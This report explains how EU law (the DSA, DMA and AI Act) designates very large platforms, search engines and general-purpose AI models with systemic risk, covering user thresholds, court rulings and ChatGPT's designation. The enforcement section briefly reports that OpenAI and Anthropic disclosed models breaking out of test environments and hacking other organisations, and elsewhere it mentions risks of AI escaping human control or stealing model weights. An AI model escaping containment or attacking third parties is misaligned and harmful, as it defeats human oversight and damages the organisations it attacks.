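# How EU law decides which online platforms and general-purpose AI models are systemically significant

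## Three EU laws and what designation changes

Three European Union laws put heavier duties on a small group of digital services and AI models whose failures could affect society or the market as a whole. The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), both adopted in 2022, cover online services, and the AI Act of 2024 covers artificial intelligence. Each law has its own test for which services or models qualify, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, is the main enforcer of all three. A company can fall under one law or several. Alphabet, for example, runs Google Search, which is a very large search engine under the DSA. Alphabet is also a gatekeeper under the DMA, and its Gemini models come under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models.

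The DSA regulates services that carry or index other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its drafters were concerned about illegal goods and content, and about the damage that a platform's design can do to its users and to public debate. Every service the DSA covers has some basic duties, and national authorities supervise most of them. Very large online platforms and search engines have extra duties. The Commission designates a service as very large, by adopting a decision that names it, once the service has at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU (people or businesses that used it or saw its content). The Commission itself then enforces the extra duties.

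The DMA deals with economic power. When businesses depend on one company's app store, search engine or marketplace to reach customers, that company can dictate terms, favour its own products and keep rivals out. The law calls such a company a gatekeeper. The Commission designates gatekeepers based on their size and number of users, and its decision lists which of their services the rules cover.

Most of the AI Act concerns finished AI systems and imposes duties that depend on their use. Sorting job applications, for example, brings more duties than filtering spam. General-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many products, have their own chapter. The Parliament and the Council added it to the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The chapter's upper tier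 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. In its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists the dangers it associates with these models: incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but Article 88, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce this chapter and requires it to entrust that work to its AI Office.

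### Status by decision and status by law

The DSA's top-tier duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its designation decision, so even a platform with 60 million users in the EU may have none of these duties before then. Similarly, a company that meets the DMA's numerical test must tell the Commission, but the conduct rules bind it only after the Commission has listed the service and a further period of up to six months has passed.

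The AI Act's main route to the upper tier requires no designation decision. Under Article 51, a model belongs to that tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Because capability is hard to measure, a model is presumed under Article 51 to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit for counting training computation). The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts, by weighing the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII.

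A provider has to work out for itself whether its model meets the threshold, often before training has finished. Article 52 of the AI Act gives it two weeks to notify the Commission after the threshold is met or "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer that has planned the computation for a training run will usually know in advance. If it wrongly concludes that its model falls short, the duties still apply and it is in breach of them. A platform that has published its user numbers honestly is not in breach of the duties that follow designation while it waits for the Commission's decision.

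A company can challenge a designation before the EU's General Court because it is a formal decision. A provider whose model enters the tier by law has no such decision to challenge at the outset, but it can submit arguments with its notification to show that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the tier.

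The AI Act takes this approach because only the developer knows exactly how much computation went into a model, whereas outsiders can estimate how many people visit a website. A procedure that began after release could also leave the model in use for months without the extra safeguards. However, the approach creates uncertainty for developers whose models are near the threshold. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported to it, it may designate the model itself.

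### What the status adds

Each year after a service is designated under the DSA, its provider must assess the service's systemic risks, take measures against them and pay for an independent audit. The provider must also give vetted researchers access to data, keep a public archive of the ads it carries and offer users recommendations that do not rely on profiling. These duties can cover AI features inside a platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexually explicit images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

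A gatekeeper must follow a list of rules. It may not rank its own products above those of rivals, or combine personal data from separate services without the user's consent. If it runs an operating system, it must let users install apps from outside its own store. The Commission does not have to prove harm to competition case by case, as it would under ordinary competition law.

The AI Act's upper tier adds to duties that every provider of a general-purpose AI model already has. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for the companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, adds four things for models with systemic risk:

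- evaluation of the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assessment and mitigation of systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- tracking and reporting of serious incidents to the AI Office;
- adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

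The change affects open-source developers most. Article 53 exempts them from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence, but the exemption does not apply to models in the upper tier.

Providers may use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, to show that they comply. The code gives them less protection than a harmonised European standard would, because only a standard creates a legal presumption of conformity. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose AI models.

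### Fines and enforcement

The DMA allows the largest fines, up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for a repeated infringement. Under the DSA the maximum is 6%. Article 101 of the AI Act sets it at 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. The fixed sum is the higher figure for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall its model, which may worry a company that depends on a single model more than a fine would.

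The two platform laws took effect before the rules for general-purpose AI models. The DSA's top-tier duties took effect for the first designated services in late August 2023, and the whole law has applied since 17 February 2024. The DMA has applied since 2 May 2023, and the first gatekeepers had to comply by 7 March 2024. Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

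In the year between, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on their Article 55 duties, so the status already affected what a company had to answer.

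Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, outlined the questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they would stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, a total the Commission confirmed on 1 September (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. A company that ignores one can expect a second request and then a fine.

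OpenAI and Anthropic received further requests in October, after both had disclosed that their models broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Legal experts doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. However, Article 55 lists development among the sources of risk that a provider must assess.

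### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The DSA doesn't define "systemic risk", but it lists four categories of risk that designated providers must assess: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and harms linked to gender-based violence, public health and minors (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*). Designation depends on the number of users rather than on these risks, so a service with enough users has to carry out the assessment even if it turns out to be fairly harmless.

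Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk by three requirements. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. Either reach or harm can satisfy the second requirement, so a model with few users can still pose a systemic risk.

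The AI Act should be clearer about how the definition fits with the classification rule. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because otherwise even a model with near-perfect guardrails would be placed in the upper tier just for being advanced. The text only partly supports this reading. Article 51 makes high-impact capabilities enough for classification, and Article 52 treats the absence of systemic risk as an exception that the provider has to prove. In practice, a model's capabilities put it in the upper tier, and its provider can then argue from the definition that it doesn't belong there.

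The word "specific" is harder to interpret. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than less advanced ones do. Hardly any risk would qualify if it had to exist only in the most advanced models, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. On this reading, the law excludes serious dangers that are just as great in older models. They think this is a mistake, citing the sexualised deepfakes that people make with ordinary image models. They also object that a model could lose its status when newer ones become more advanced, although its risks have not changed. The compute presumption reduces this second problem, because a model trained with more compute than the threshold stays within the presumption however advanced newer models become, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

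The AI Act and the DSA both apply when a company builds a model into a designated platform or search engine. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a provider that follows the DSA is presumed to meet the AI Act's risk duties, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this can work only if the DSA assessment examines the risks the AI adds, including how a recommendation system can spread a model's errors to millions of people.

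The tests for designation use different variables. The table lists the AI Act's two routes separately because the number of users matters only in the second.

| Route into the status | Users | Money | Compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA: Commission decision | Yes | No | No | No |
| DMA: Commission decision | Yes, consumers and businesses | Yes, turnover or market value | No | No |
| AI Act: by law | No | No | Yes, as a presumption | Yes |
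| AI Act: Commission decision | Yes, as one criterion | Only training cost, as a proxy for compute | Yes, as one criterion | Yes, as one criterion |

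## The 45 million user threshold for platforms and search engines

Article 33 of the DSA sets the threshold at 45 million average monthly active recipients. Recital 76, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, describes this number as an "operational threshold" equal to 10% of the EU's population. According to the recital, the risks a service poses may have a disproportionate impact in the EU once the service reaches a significant share of the public. The recital gives no reason for setting that share at 10%.

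The threshold changes only when the EU's population has risen or fallen by at least 5% since 2020, or since the last adjustment, according to the text of Article 33 in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. The Commission must then adjust the threshold to 10% of the new population, rounded to a whole million. It does so by delegated act, a measure that changes or fills in details of a law without a new legislative procedure. The EU had about 447 million people in 2020, so its population would have to reach roughly 470 million before the threshold rose to 47 million. The population was about 450 million in 2025.

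Parliament and the Council also added a short-term review clause so that they could adapt the threshold if necessary, according to the European Commission's November 2025 report on Article 33. The threshold is still 45 million.

### From a published figure to a designation

Platforms and search engines report their own user figures. They had to publish the first by 17 February 2023 and must update them at least every six months, as the European Commission's *DSA* page explains. Each figure is a monthly average over the previous six months. A platform with 40, 42, 44, 46, 49 and 52 million active recipients in successive months would average 45.5 million, so it would qualify even though it was below 45 million for half the period. A service used by a different 20 million people each month would average 20 million, although 120 million people would have used it over the six months.

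The provider's figure does not bind the Commission. Under Article 24, the Commission or the national authority can ask how the provider calculated the figure and what data it used. Article 33 allows the Commission to base its decision on the published figure, on the answers to such questions or on "any other information available" to it. The Commission can therefore designate a service even if its provider publishes no figure or an implausibly low one. If the Commission relies on anything other than the published figure, it must give the provider ten working days to comment before it decides.

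Amazon's online store went through the designation procedure in just over two months, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2025). Amazon announced on 17 February 2023 that it had more than 45 million active recipients, and the Commission sent its preliminary findings five days later. Luxembourg, where Amazon has its EU base, raised no objection. Amazon sent comments in March but did not dispute that it met the threshold, and the Commission designated the store on 25 April.

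The Commission used the providers' own data to designate the first group of 17 platforms, including Amazon's store, and two search engines (full list in European Commission, *Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines*, 2023). It has also used its own count. Its list of designated services gives Pornhub's figure as "above 45" million, with a note that the Commission determined it.

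That list, updated on 6 November 2026, contains 28 designated services (25 platforms and three search engines), up from 24 at the end of 2025. The Commission added WhatsApp in January 2026 and Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT on 31 August. Because of the four-month delay, the duties of those last three could not begin before the end of December. The largest service is YouTube, with 416.6 million monthly users, while Roblox qualified with 46.6 million. Peers (2026) points out in *Digital Services Act* that nearly half of the companies are from outside the United States.

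### Small companies with large services

Article 19 of the DSA, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, exempts small companies from most of the duties in the section on online platforms. Under the EU's standard definition, a small company has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. These companies do not have to publish user figures, but they must supply them if an authority asks.

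A small company loses this protection when its platform is designated as very large, because Article 19 applies the platform rules to every very large online platform. The top-tier duties have no exemption for small companies. A video site with 20 employees and 50 million monthly visitors in the EU would have the same top-tier duties as YouTube, including an internal compliance function. This is because the threshold measures the service's audience, which is no less exposed when the staff is small.

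The annual fee that pays for the Commission's supervision is capped at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year, so a company that made a loss pays nothing. The other costs have no such limit. Small companies don't have to publish their user numbers, so the Commission may have to find out for itself that one of them has crossed the threshold. This makes its right to use outside data more important.

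### How a service loses the status

The Commission must end a service's designation once the service has stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year, and the extra duties continue for four months after the provider is notified. A service therefore keeps these duties for at least 16 months after its user numbers fall below the threshold. Leaving the top tier is deliberately slower than entering it, which can happen based on one six-month average. If leaving were as quick, a platform with about 45 million users could move in and out of the tier every few months, and its auditors might never complete a full year's review.

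Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site run by the Cyprus-based company Technius, is the only service on the Commission's list to have lost its designation. The Commission designated it on 20 December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025, after finding that the site was below the threshold. The duties that came with designation stopped four months later, in late September.

On the day it ended Stripchat's designation, the Commission also opened an investigation into the site. It issued preliminary findings in March 2026, after the top-tier duties had lapsed. Technius continued its court challenge to the original designation, and the headnote of the judgment in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) records that the company still had an interest in the case. A provider can thus contest its designation after leaving the top tier, which makes sense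 because it may have paid fees and may face penalties for its time there.

### Who counts as an active recipient

The DSA defines an active recipient separately for platforms and search engines. According to EUmonitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, an active recipient of a platform is anyone who has asked it to host information or has come across information that it hosts and displays. Someone who posts a video or lists a product for sale counts, and so does someone who watches the video or sees the product. An active recipient of a search engine is someone who has entered a query and seen the results. The owners of the websites in those results do not count, because they haven't used the search engine.

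A person therefore counts as a user of a platform if they see content on it. According to Recital 77, they don't have to click, comment, share or buy anything. Someone who watches one video in a month counts as much as someone who posts every day, whether or not they have an account.

People without accounts are hard to count because a provider can't easily tell whether two visits came from the same person. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users a month and 132.5 million visits from people who were not logged in. One person may make many of those visits, and some visitors may be members who haven't signed in, so the number of active recipients could lie anywhere between 45.2 million and 177.7 million. LinkedIn passes the 45 million threshold on logged-in users alone, but only by 0.2 million. With slightly fewer of them, its status would have depended on the logged-out count.

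People who use several devices cause the opposite problem. Under Recital 77, providers should count each person once where possible, even if they use both the website and the app. A site that recognises only browsers or devices will count a person twice if they visit on both a phone and a laptop. The provider may not know how many devices its visitors use on average, so it may not know whether it meets the threshold. If it records 60 million devices, an average of 1.5 per visitor would mean 40 million visitors, which is below the threshold, while an average of 1.2 would mean 50 million, which is above it.

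Bots inflate the figures too. The recital allows, but does not require, providers to exclude automated users if they can do so without further tracking or processing of personal data. Two honest providers with the same traffic can therefore publish different numbers. According to the recital, the DSA also does not require providers to track individuals. This protects privacy, but a provider that does little tracking has less evidence for identifying duplicate users, so its figure may be higher than that of a rival that tracks its users closely.

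The published figures also vary in precision. The software company SAP's *Monthly Active Recipients According to the DSA* gives an exact total of 221,338, whereas the photo site Pexels says only that it had fewer than 45 million users between January and June 2026. The Commission's list gives Booking.com's figure as "above 45" million, with a note that the Commission may still take action under the publication rule. A vague figure does little harm when a service is far below the threshold, but it gives outsiders no warning that a fast-growing service may soon be designated.

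### Zalando and its 83 million shoppers

The largest dispute over counting so far concerns Zalando, a German online fashion shop. Zalando sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods on the site through its Partner Programme. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users and designated the site in April 2023. Zalando sued, arguing that only about 30 million of them should count.

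The case depended on the fact that only part of Zalando's site is an online platform. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), the General Court accepted that Zalando's own sales fall outside the definition, because Zalando stores no information from anyone else when it sells its own products. The Partner Programme is different because the product information comes at least partly from outside sellers. Zalando checks and edits their descriptions and photographs, but the General Court held that this does not make them Zalando's own information.

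The relevant number was therefore how many people had seen information from outside sellers. Zalando estimated this by multiplying its total users by those sellers' share of the value of goods sold. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) gives the result as about 31 million, which implies that outside sellers accounted for roughly 37% of sales.

The Court rejected the estimate because this method measures purchases, while the law counts people who have seen the content. A shopper who looks at ten pairs of shoes from outside sellers and then buys a shirt from Zalando itself has seen third-party information but added nothing to those sellers' sales.

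The Court held that the Commission could treat all 83 million Zalando users as having seen partners' information, because Zalando could not separate those who had seen it from those who hadn't. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, they shared one product page, with the same text and images, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or other details.

Fewer than 83 million people may actually have seen products from outside sellers. But the Commission needed only 45 million, or about 54% of Zalando's users, and a rough calculation suggests that the true number was probably higher than that. If outside sellers supplied 37% of the products people looked at, in line with their share of sales, and each person's choices were random, someone who looked at two products would have a 60% chance of seeing at least one from an outside seller (1 − 0.63²). With five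 products, the chance rises to 90%. Real shoppers don't choose at random, and some may buy only Zalando's own brands, so the calculation can't establish what any individual saw, but it shows why outside sellers' share of sales is likely to underestimate the share of users who saw their products.

The ruling puts the risk of poor data on the provider, which may count only the relevant users if it can reliably separate them but may otherwise have to accept the full total. For WhatsApp, by contrast, the Commission counted only the users of its channels feature, 51.7 million in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS. Providers of mixed services now have a reason to make the seller or source of each item clear and to keep records of who saw it. Zalando now reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content, but the Commission publishes providers'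 figures without endorsing their methods.

Zalando also argued that providers could not know how to count their users because the Commission had never laid down a method. The Court rejected this argument, holding that the provider has to choose a reliable method that doesn't underestimate its number of users, and that some flexibility does not make the law too uncertain to apply. Zalando pointed to the different methods that other companies use, but according to A&L Goodbody, the Court answered that some of those companies may not be following the law properly.

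Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025 (case C-724/25 P, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports that the six grounds of appeal include claims that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. The burden of proof claim matters more for other companies, because if Zalando wins on it, the Commission may have to show how many people saw third-party content, using data that only the platform could have collected. There was no sign of a ruling by early December 2026.

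### The missing counting method

A week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court ruled on the Commission's own count of users in Meta's and TikTok's challenges to their supervisory fees for 2023. The DSA divides the cost of supervision among designated services partly by user numbers, so a method that gives a service a higher count also increases its share of the cost.

To calculate the fees, the Commission applied one method to every service, using data from the analytics companies SensorTower and Similarweb, and described the method in an annex to each fee decision. TikTok objected that the Commission should have used the user numbers that providers had published. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2025) rejected that argument. Providers had counted in different ways and some had not given the Commission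 their data, so the Commission had good reason to use a common method. The fee also depends on each service's size relative to the others, which makes consistency more important than an exact count.

The Commission lost because it had set out its method for counting users in an annex instead of a delegated act. The DSA requires a delegated act for the detailed method of calculating fees, and the Court held that counting users is an essential part of that method. By using an annex, the Commission had avoided two checks that apply to delegated acts. It must consult experts from the member states before adopting one, and Parliament or the Council can object before it takes effect.

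The Court annulled the fee decisions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union reports the same result for Meta. However, the companies did not get their money back at once, because their obligation to pay was not in doubt and an immediate refund could have left the Commission without funds for supervision. The Court kept the decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to correct the mistake.

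These rulings are consistent with the Zalando judgment because the Commission "may" adopt a delegated act on counting users for designations under Article 33, but Article 43 requires it to set out the method for fees in one. The Commission can therefore designate a service without a common method, and it can still use outside data to estimate how many users a particular service has. It cannot write a general method for all providers and attach it to individual fee decisions.

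A method adopted for fees would probably affect designations too, because the Court said in the TikTok judgment that the number of active recipients must have the same meaning throughout the DSA. Once the Commission had defined how to treat duplicate devices or visitors without accounts when calculating fees, it would find it difficult to justify a different approach when deciding whether to designate a platform with 44 or 46 million users.

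So far the Commission has defended its approach in court instead of replacing it. It appealed against the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*), and the TikTok judgment is also under appeal. The 12 months cannot begin while the appeals are pending, because the judgments are not final. In February 2026, *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had made a common counting method a lower priority. A&L Goodbody had suggested that the Zalando ruling might reduce the pressure to adopt one, because designations can be upheld without one.

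The delay has led to further litigation. The Commission charged €54.8 million in fees in 2025, and every provider paid on time. But the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven pending cases over fee decisions from three successive years. Six concern the 2025 decisions, including cases involving Amazon's store, Zalando and Stripchat, although Stripchat had left the top tier that year. Until the Court of Justice rules, each new round of fees is likely to bring more cases.

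### Whether size is a good measure of risk

Providers have also attacked the threshold. After losing its case, Zalando said that its "highly curated business model" did not pose a systemic risk (Foo, 2025, *Fashion retailer Zalando loses EU court battle over online content rules*). On this view, user numbers measure a service's reach but are a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The extra duties apply to a well-run platform with 50 million users but not to a badly run one with 5 million.

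Amazon made the fullest version of this argument before the General Court. It accepted that its store had more than 45 million users, but asked the Court to set aside Article 33 for marketplaces, arguing that it breached fundamental rights, including equal treatment and the freedom to conduct a business. Amazon said that sellers of illegal and dangerous goods mostly use small marketplaces, social networks or the dark web, because large marketplaces have reputations to protect. It also said that marketplaces do not form a "system" as banks do, because one bank's failure can cause others to fail, whereas problems at one online shop do not spread to others.

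In its judgment of 19 November 2025, the General Court of the European Union rejected every part of the claim. It rejected the comparison with banks because systemic risks under the DSA are risks to society that could affect a large part of the population, so a marketplace can pose one without being connected to any other. Amazon had also acknowledged that people could market illegal products on marketplaces of any size. The Court said that even if Amazon's checks had worked well up to then, a marketplace with 45 million users could expose a very large number of people to illegal content if those checks failed in future.

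User numbers are a good guide to total harm only if services' safety records differ less than their sizes do. Suppose a marketplace with 5 million users exposes one in 500 of them to a dangerous product each month, and another with 180 million users exposes one in 10,000. The smaller site is 20 times as risky for each user, but it exposes 10,000 people and the larger one exposes 18,000, so the Court's argument holds. If the smaller site's rate rises to one in 100, however, it exposes 50,000 people, more than the larger site, but remains outside the top tier.

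Amazon argued that lawmakers could instead have added qualitative criteria, such as a platform's effect on society, or made the threshold a presumption that a company could rebut, as in the DMA. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when drafting the DSA, but decided that judging each platform individually would take longer, cost more and create legal uncertainty. Amazon did not dispute the extra time and cost, but replied that because only a few platforms were involved, the additional work would have been modest compared with what designation costs them. That is a reasonable point, but the Court found it enough that the alternatives would delay the duties and use resources the Commission needed for other work.

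A provider can therefore contest designation only by disputing the count or by arguing that its service isn't a platform, as Zalando did. Evidence that the service is safe becomes relevant only afterwards, in the annual risk assessment.

The judgment supports the threshold less strongly than the result suggests. EU courts give lawmakers wide discretion over complex economic and social choices, and the Court would have struck down the rule only if it had been "manifestly inappropriate". It found that large marketplaces can create systemic risks and that the distinction was not arbitrary. It did not have to decide whether user numbers are the best available measure, or even a particularly good one. Amazon had until about the end of January 2026 to appeal, and it is unclear whether it did.

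The Commission's enforcement record offers some evidence of how well the threshold selects risky services. Its list shows formal proceedings against 12 of the 28 designated services, all of them among the 24 designated before 2026. The 12 include two marketplaces that the Commission fined in 2026, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million), so some large marketplaces do have problems. The Commission has sent Amazon's store three requests for information but has not opened proceedings, and the list shows no enforcement action against Wikipedia. The record is an imperfect test because the Commission has limited staff and chooses its cases. It also provides no evidence about services below the threshold, where Amazon said the greater danger lay.

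The threshold is least convincing for platforms that serve a single country. Only Germany, France, Italy and Spain have more than 45 million inhabitants, so a social network that every person in Poland used each month would remain below it. Amazon argued that this made no sense for risks to elections, which are mostly national. The Court replied that Amazon had not explained why such risks were only national, given that the EU has elections of its own. It added that a platform in one country is less likely to create risks for the EU as a whole. The first part of that answer does little to address the objection. In December 2024 the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data in connection with Romania's elections, which it could do because TikTok is large across the EU. A platform used only in Romania, which has about 19 million people, could influence a Romanian vote just as much without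 ever reaching the threshold.

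## Which services count, and why ChatGPT was designated as a search engine

User numbers matter under the DSA only if the service is legally an online platform or an online search engine. A streaming service that showed only its own films would not meet the threshold even if it reached every household in the EU, for the same reason that Zalando's own sales fell outside the definition. Unlike most large services, a chatbot that writes its own answers is hard to classify. The Commission took more than ten months to decide that ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, is a search engine.

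### The two definitions

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which handle information that other people provide. It recognises three kinds: "mere conduit" services such as internet access, which only transmit the information; caching services, which store it briefly to speed up transmission; and hosting services, which store it at a user's request.

An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public at their request. Under Recital 14, information is spread to the public when a potentially unlimited number of people can easily access it without further action by the person who supplied it, whether or not anyone actually does. The definition therefore covers video-sharing sites but not private cloud storage.

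Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service on which users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites", or all those in one language, on any subject. The definition, reproduced in the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, allows results "in any format" in which users can find related information. The search box on a newspaper's site doesn't qualify, because it covers only that newspaper.

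The DSA does not specify which of the three kinds of intermediary service a search engine is. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is a hosting service, because it stores people's queries to improve and personalise its results. The Council had wanted to list search engines separately and give them the same liability protection as caching services, but the final law left this out. The classification matters for chatbots because a service that isn't an intermediary can't be a search engine under Article 3(j).

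### How a chatbot fits each definition

ChatGPT stores what its users type so that they can return to old conversations, but it doesn't publish them. A user can create a link that opens a conversation for anyone who has it. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that sharing by link doesn't count as spreading information to the public, because ChatGPT has no public directory or feed of shared conversations. They note that Meta's chatbot had started to show users' conversations publicly, which could make it a platform.

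Custom GPTs bring ChatGPT closer to the definition of an online platform. These are versions of the chatbot that paying users set up with their own instructions and files, and can publish for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse think that this part of ChatGPT is an online platform, but they found no public figure for how many people in the EU use custom GPTs. Only those users would count towards the threshold of 45 million, so the Commission would have needed to obtain a figure before designating ChatGPT on this basis.

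The definition of a search engine fits ChatGPT well when it searches the web. A user asks a question, ChatGPT uses outside search providers to find relevant pages, and it returns a summary with links. Website owners can keep their pages out of the results, but they can do the same with Google, and the definition only requires a service to search "in principle" all websites. Recital 119 of the AI Act describes a nearly identical product, a chatbot that searches in principle all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and combines the sources in one answer. A recital has less force than an article, and this one belongs to a different law, but it shows that lawmakers had chatbots in mind by 2024.

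ChatGPT can also answer from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this is still a form of search, because the model has absorbed patterns from much of the internet and people ask it the same kinds of question they ask a search engine. This argument is much weaker, because the model consults no website and the recital covers chatbots only to the extent that they search. The DSA's definition of an active recipient of a search engine also refers to information the service has "indexed", so Lorente and Gardhouse have to argue that a model's internal representations work like an index.

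### From 11 million users to designation

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024. It reported 11.2 million monthly users in the EU as of the end of that month and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The second figure was just below the threshold. On 22 October 2025 the company published a new average of 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*.

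The figure did not settle the legal question. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that large language models might fall under the DSA but needed "case-by-case" analysis, according to The News. Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* identified the main issue as whether live search was a separate service or part of ChatGPT. The Commission was still undecided when OpenAI raised its figure to about 159 million in April 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). A Commission source later told Agence Europe that, in the emerging view, ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct people to a website if they ask for one.

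On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms. The Reddit and Roblox decisions were more straightforward, because Reddit's users post in public discussion groups and Roblox's users publish games for others to play. The Commission covered ChatGPT in two sentences of its press release, IP/26/1772, which Pinsent Masons quote. It said that ChatGPT can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". On 6 November the Commission's list of designated services still marked the full decision as unavailable.

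OpenAI must comply within four months of notification, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports the deadline as the end of November, while the advertising news site PPC Land (2026) reports it as the end of December. The November date cannot be right, because it leaves only three months.

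ChatGPT's audience has kept growing. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search features for the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold. This is well above the 119 million users of Microsoft's Bing but below Google Search's 364 million.

### Arguments over what counts as search

The Commission adopted a functional reading, which looks at what a service does for its users rather than how it works. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this reading in February. Article 3(j) allows results in any format, so it does not require a list of links. The post also cited the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X, which interpreted the word "provider" functionally.

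People also use ChatGPT for tasks they used to do with search engines. Lorente and Gardhouse cite data from the analytics company Similarweb showing that ChatGPT sent people to news sites 25 million times between January and May 2025, compared with 1 million the year before. Google and Bing have also added AI-written summaries to their results. If a written answer didn't count as a search result, the law would treat similar answers differently depending on whether they appeared above a list of links. This is a good reason to include ChatGPT when it searches the web, but not when it answers without searching.

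The main objection is that the DSA covers companies that handle other people's content, whereas ChatGPT produces its own. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes it as part search engine, part platform and part something closer to a publisher, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in 2023 that large generative models aren't hosting services, because the model writes the text and the user only asks for it. If they are right, and ChatGPT isn't a conduit or a cache either, it isn't an intermediary service, so Article 3(j) cannot apply.

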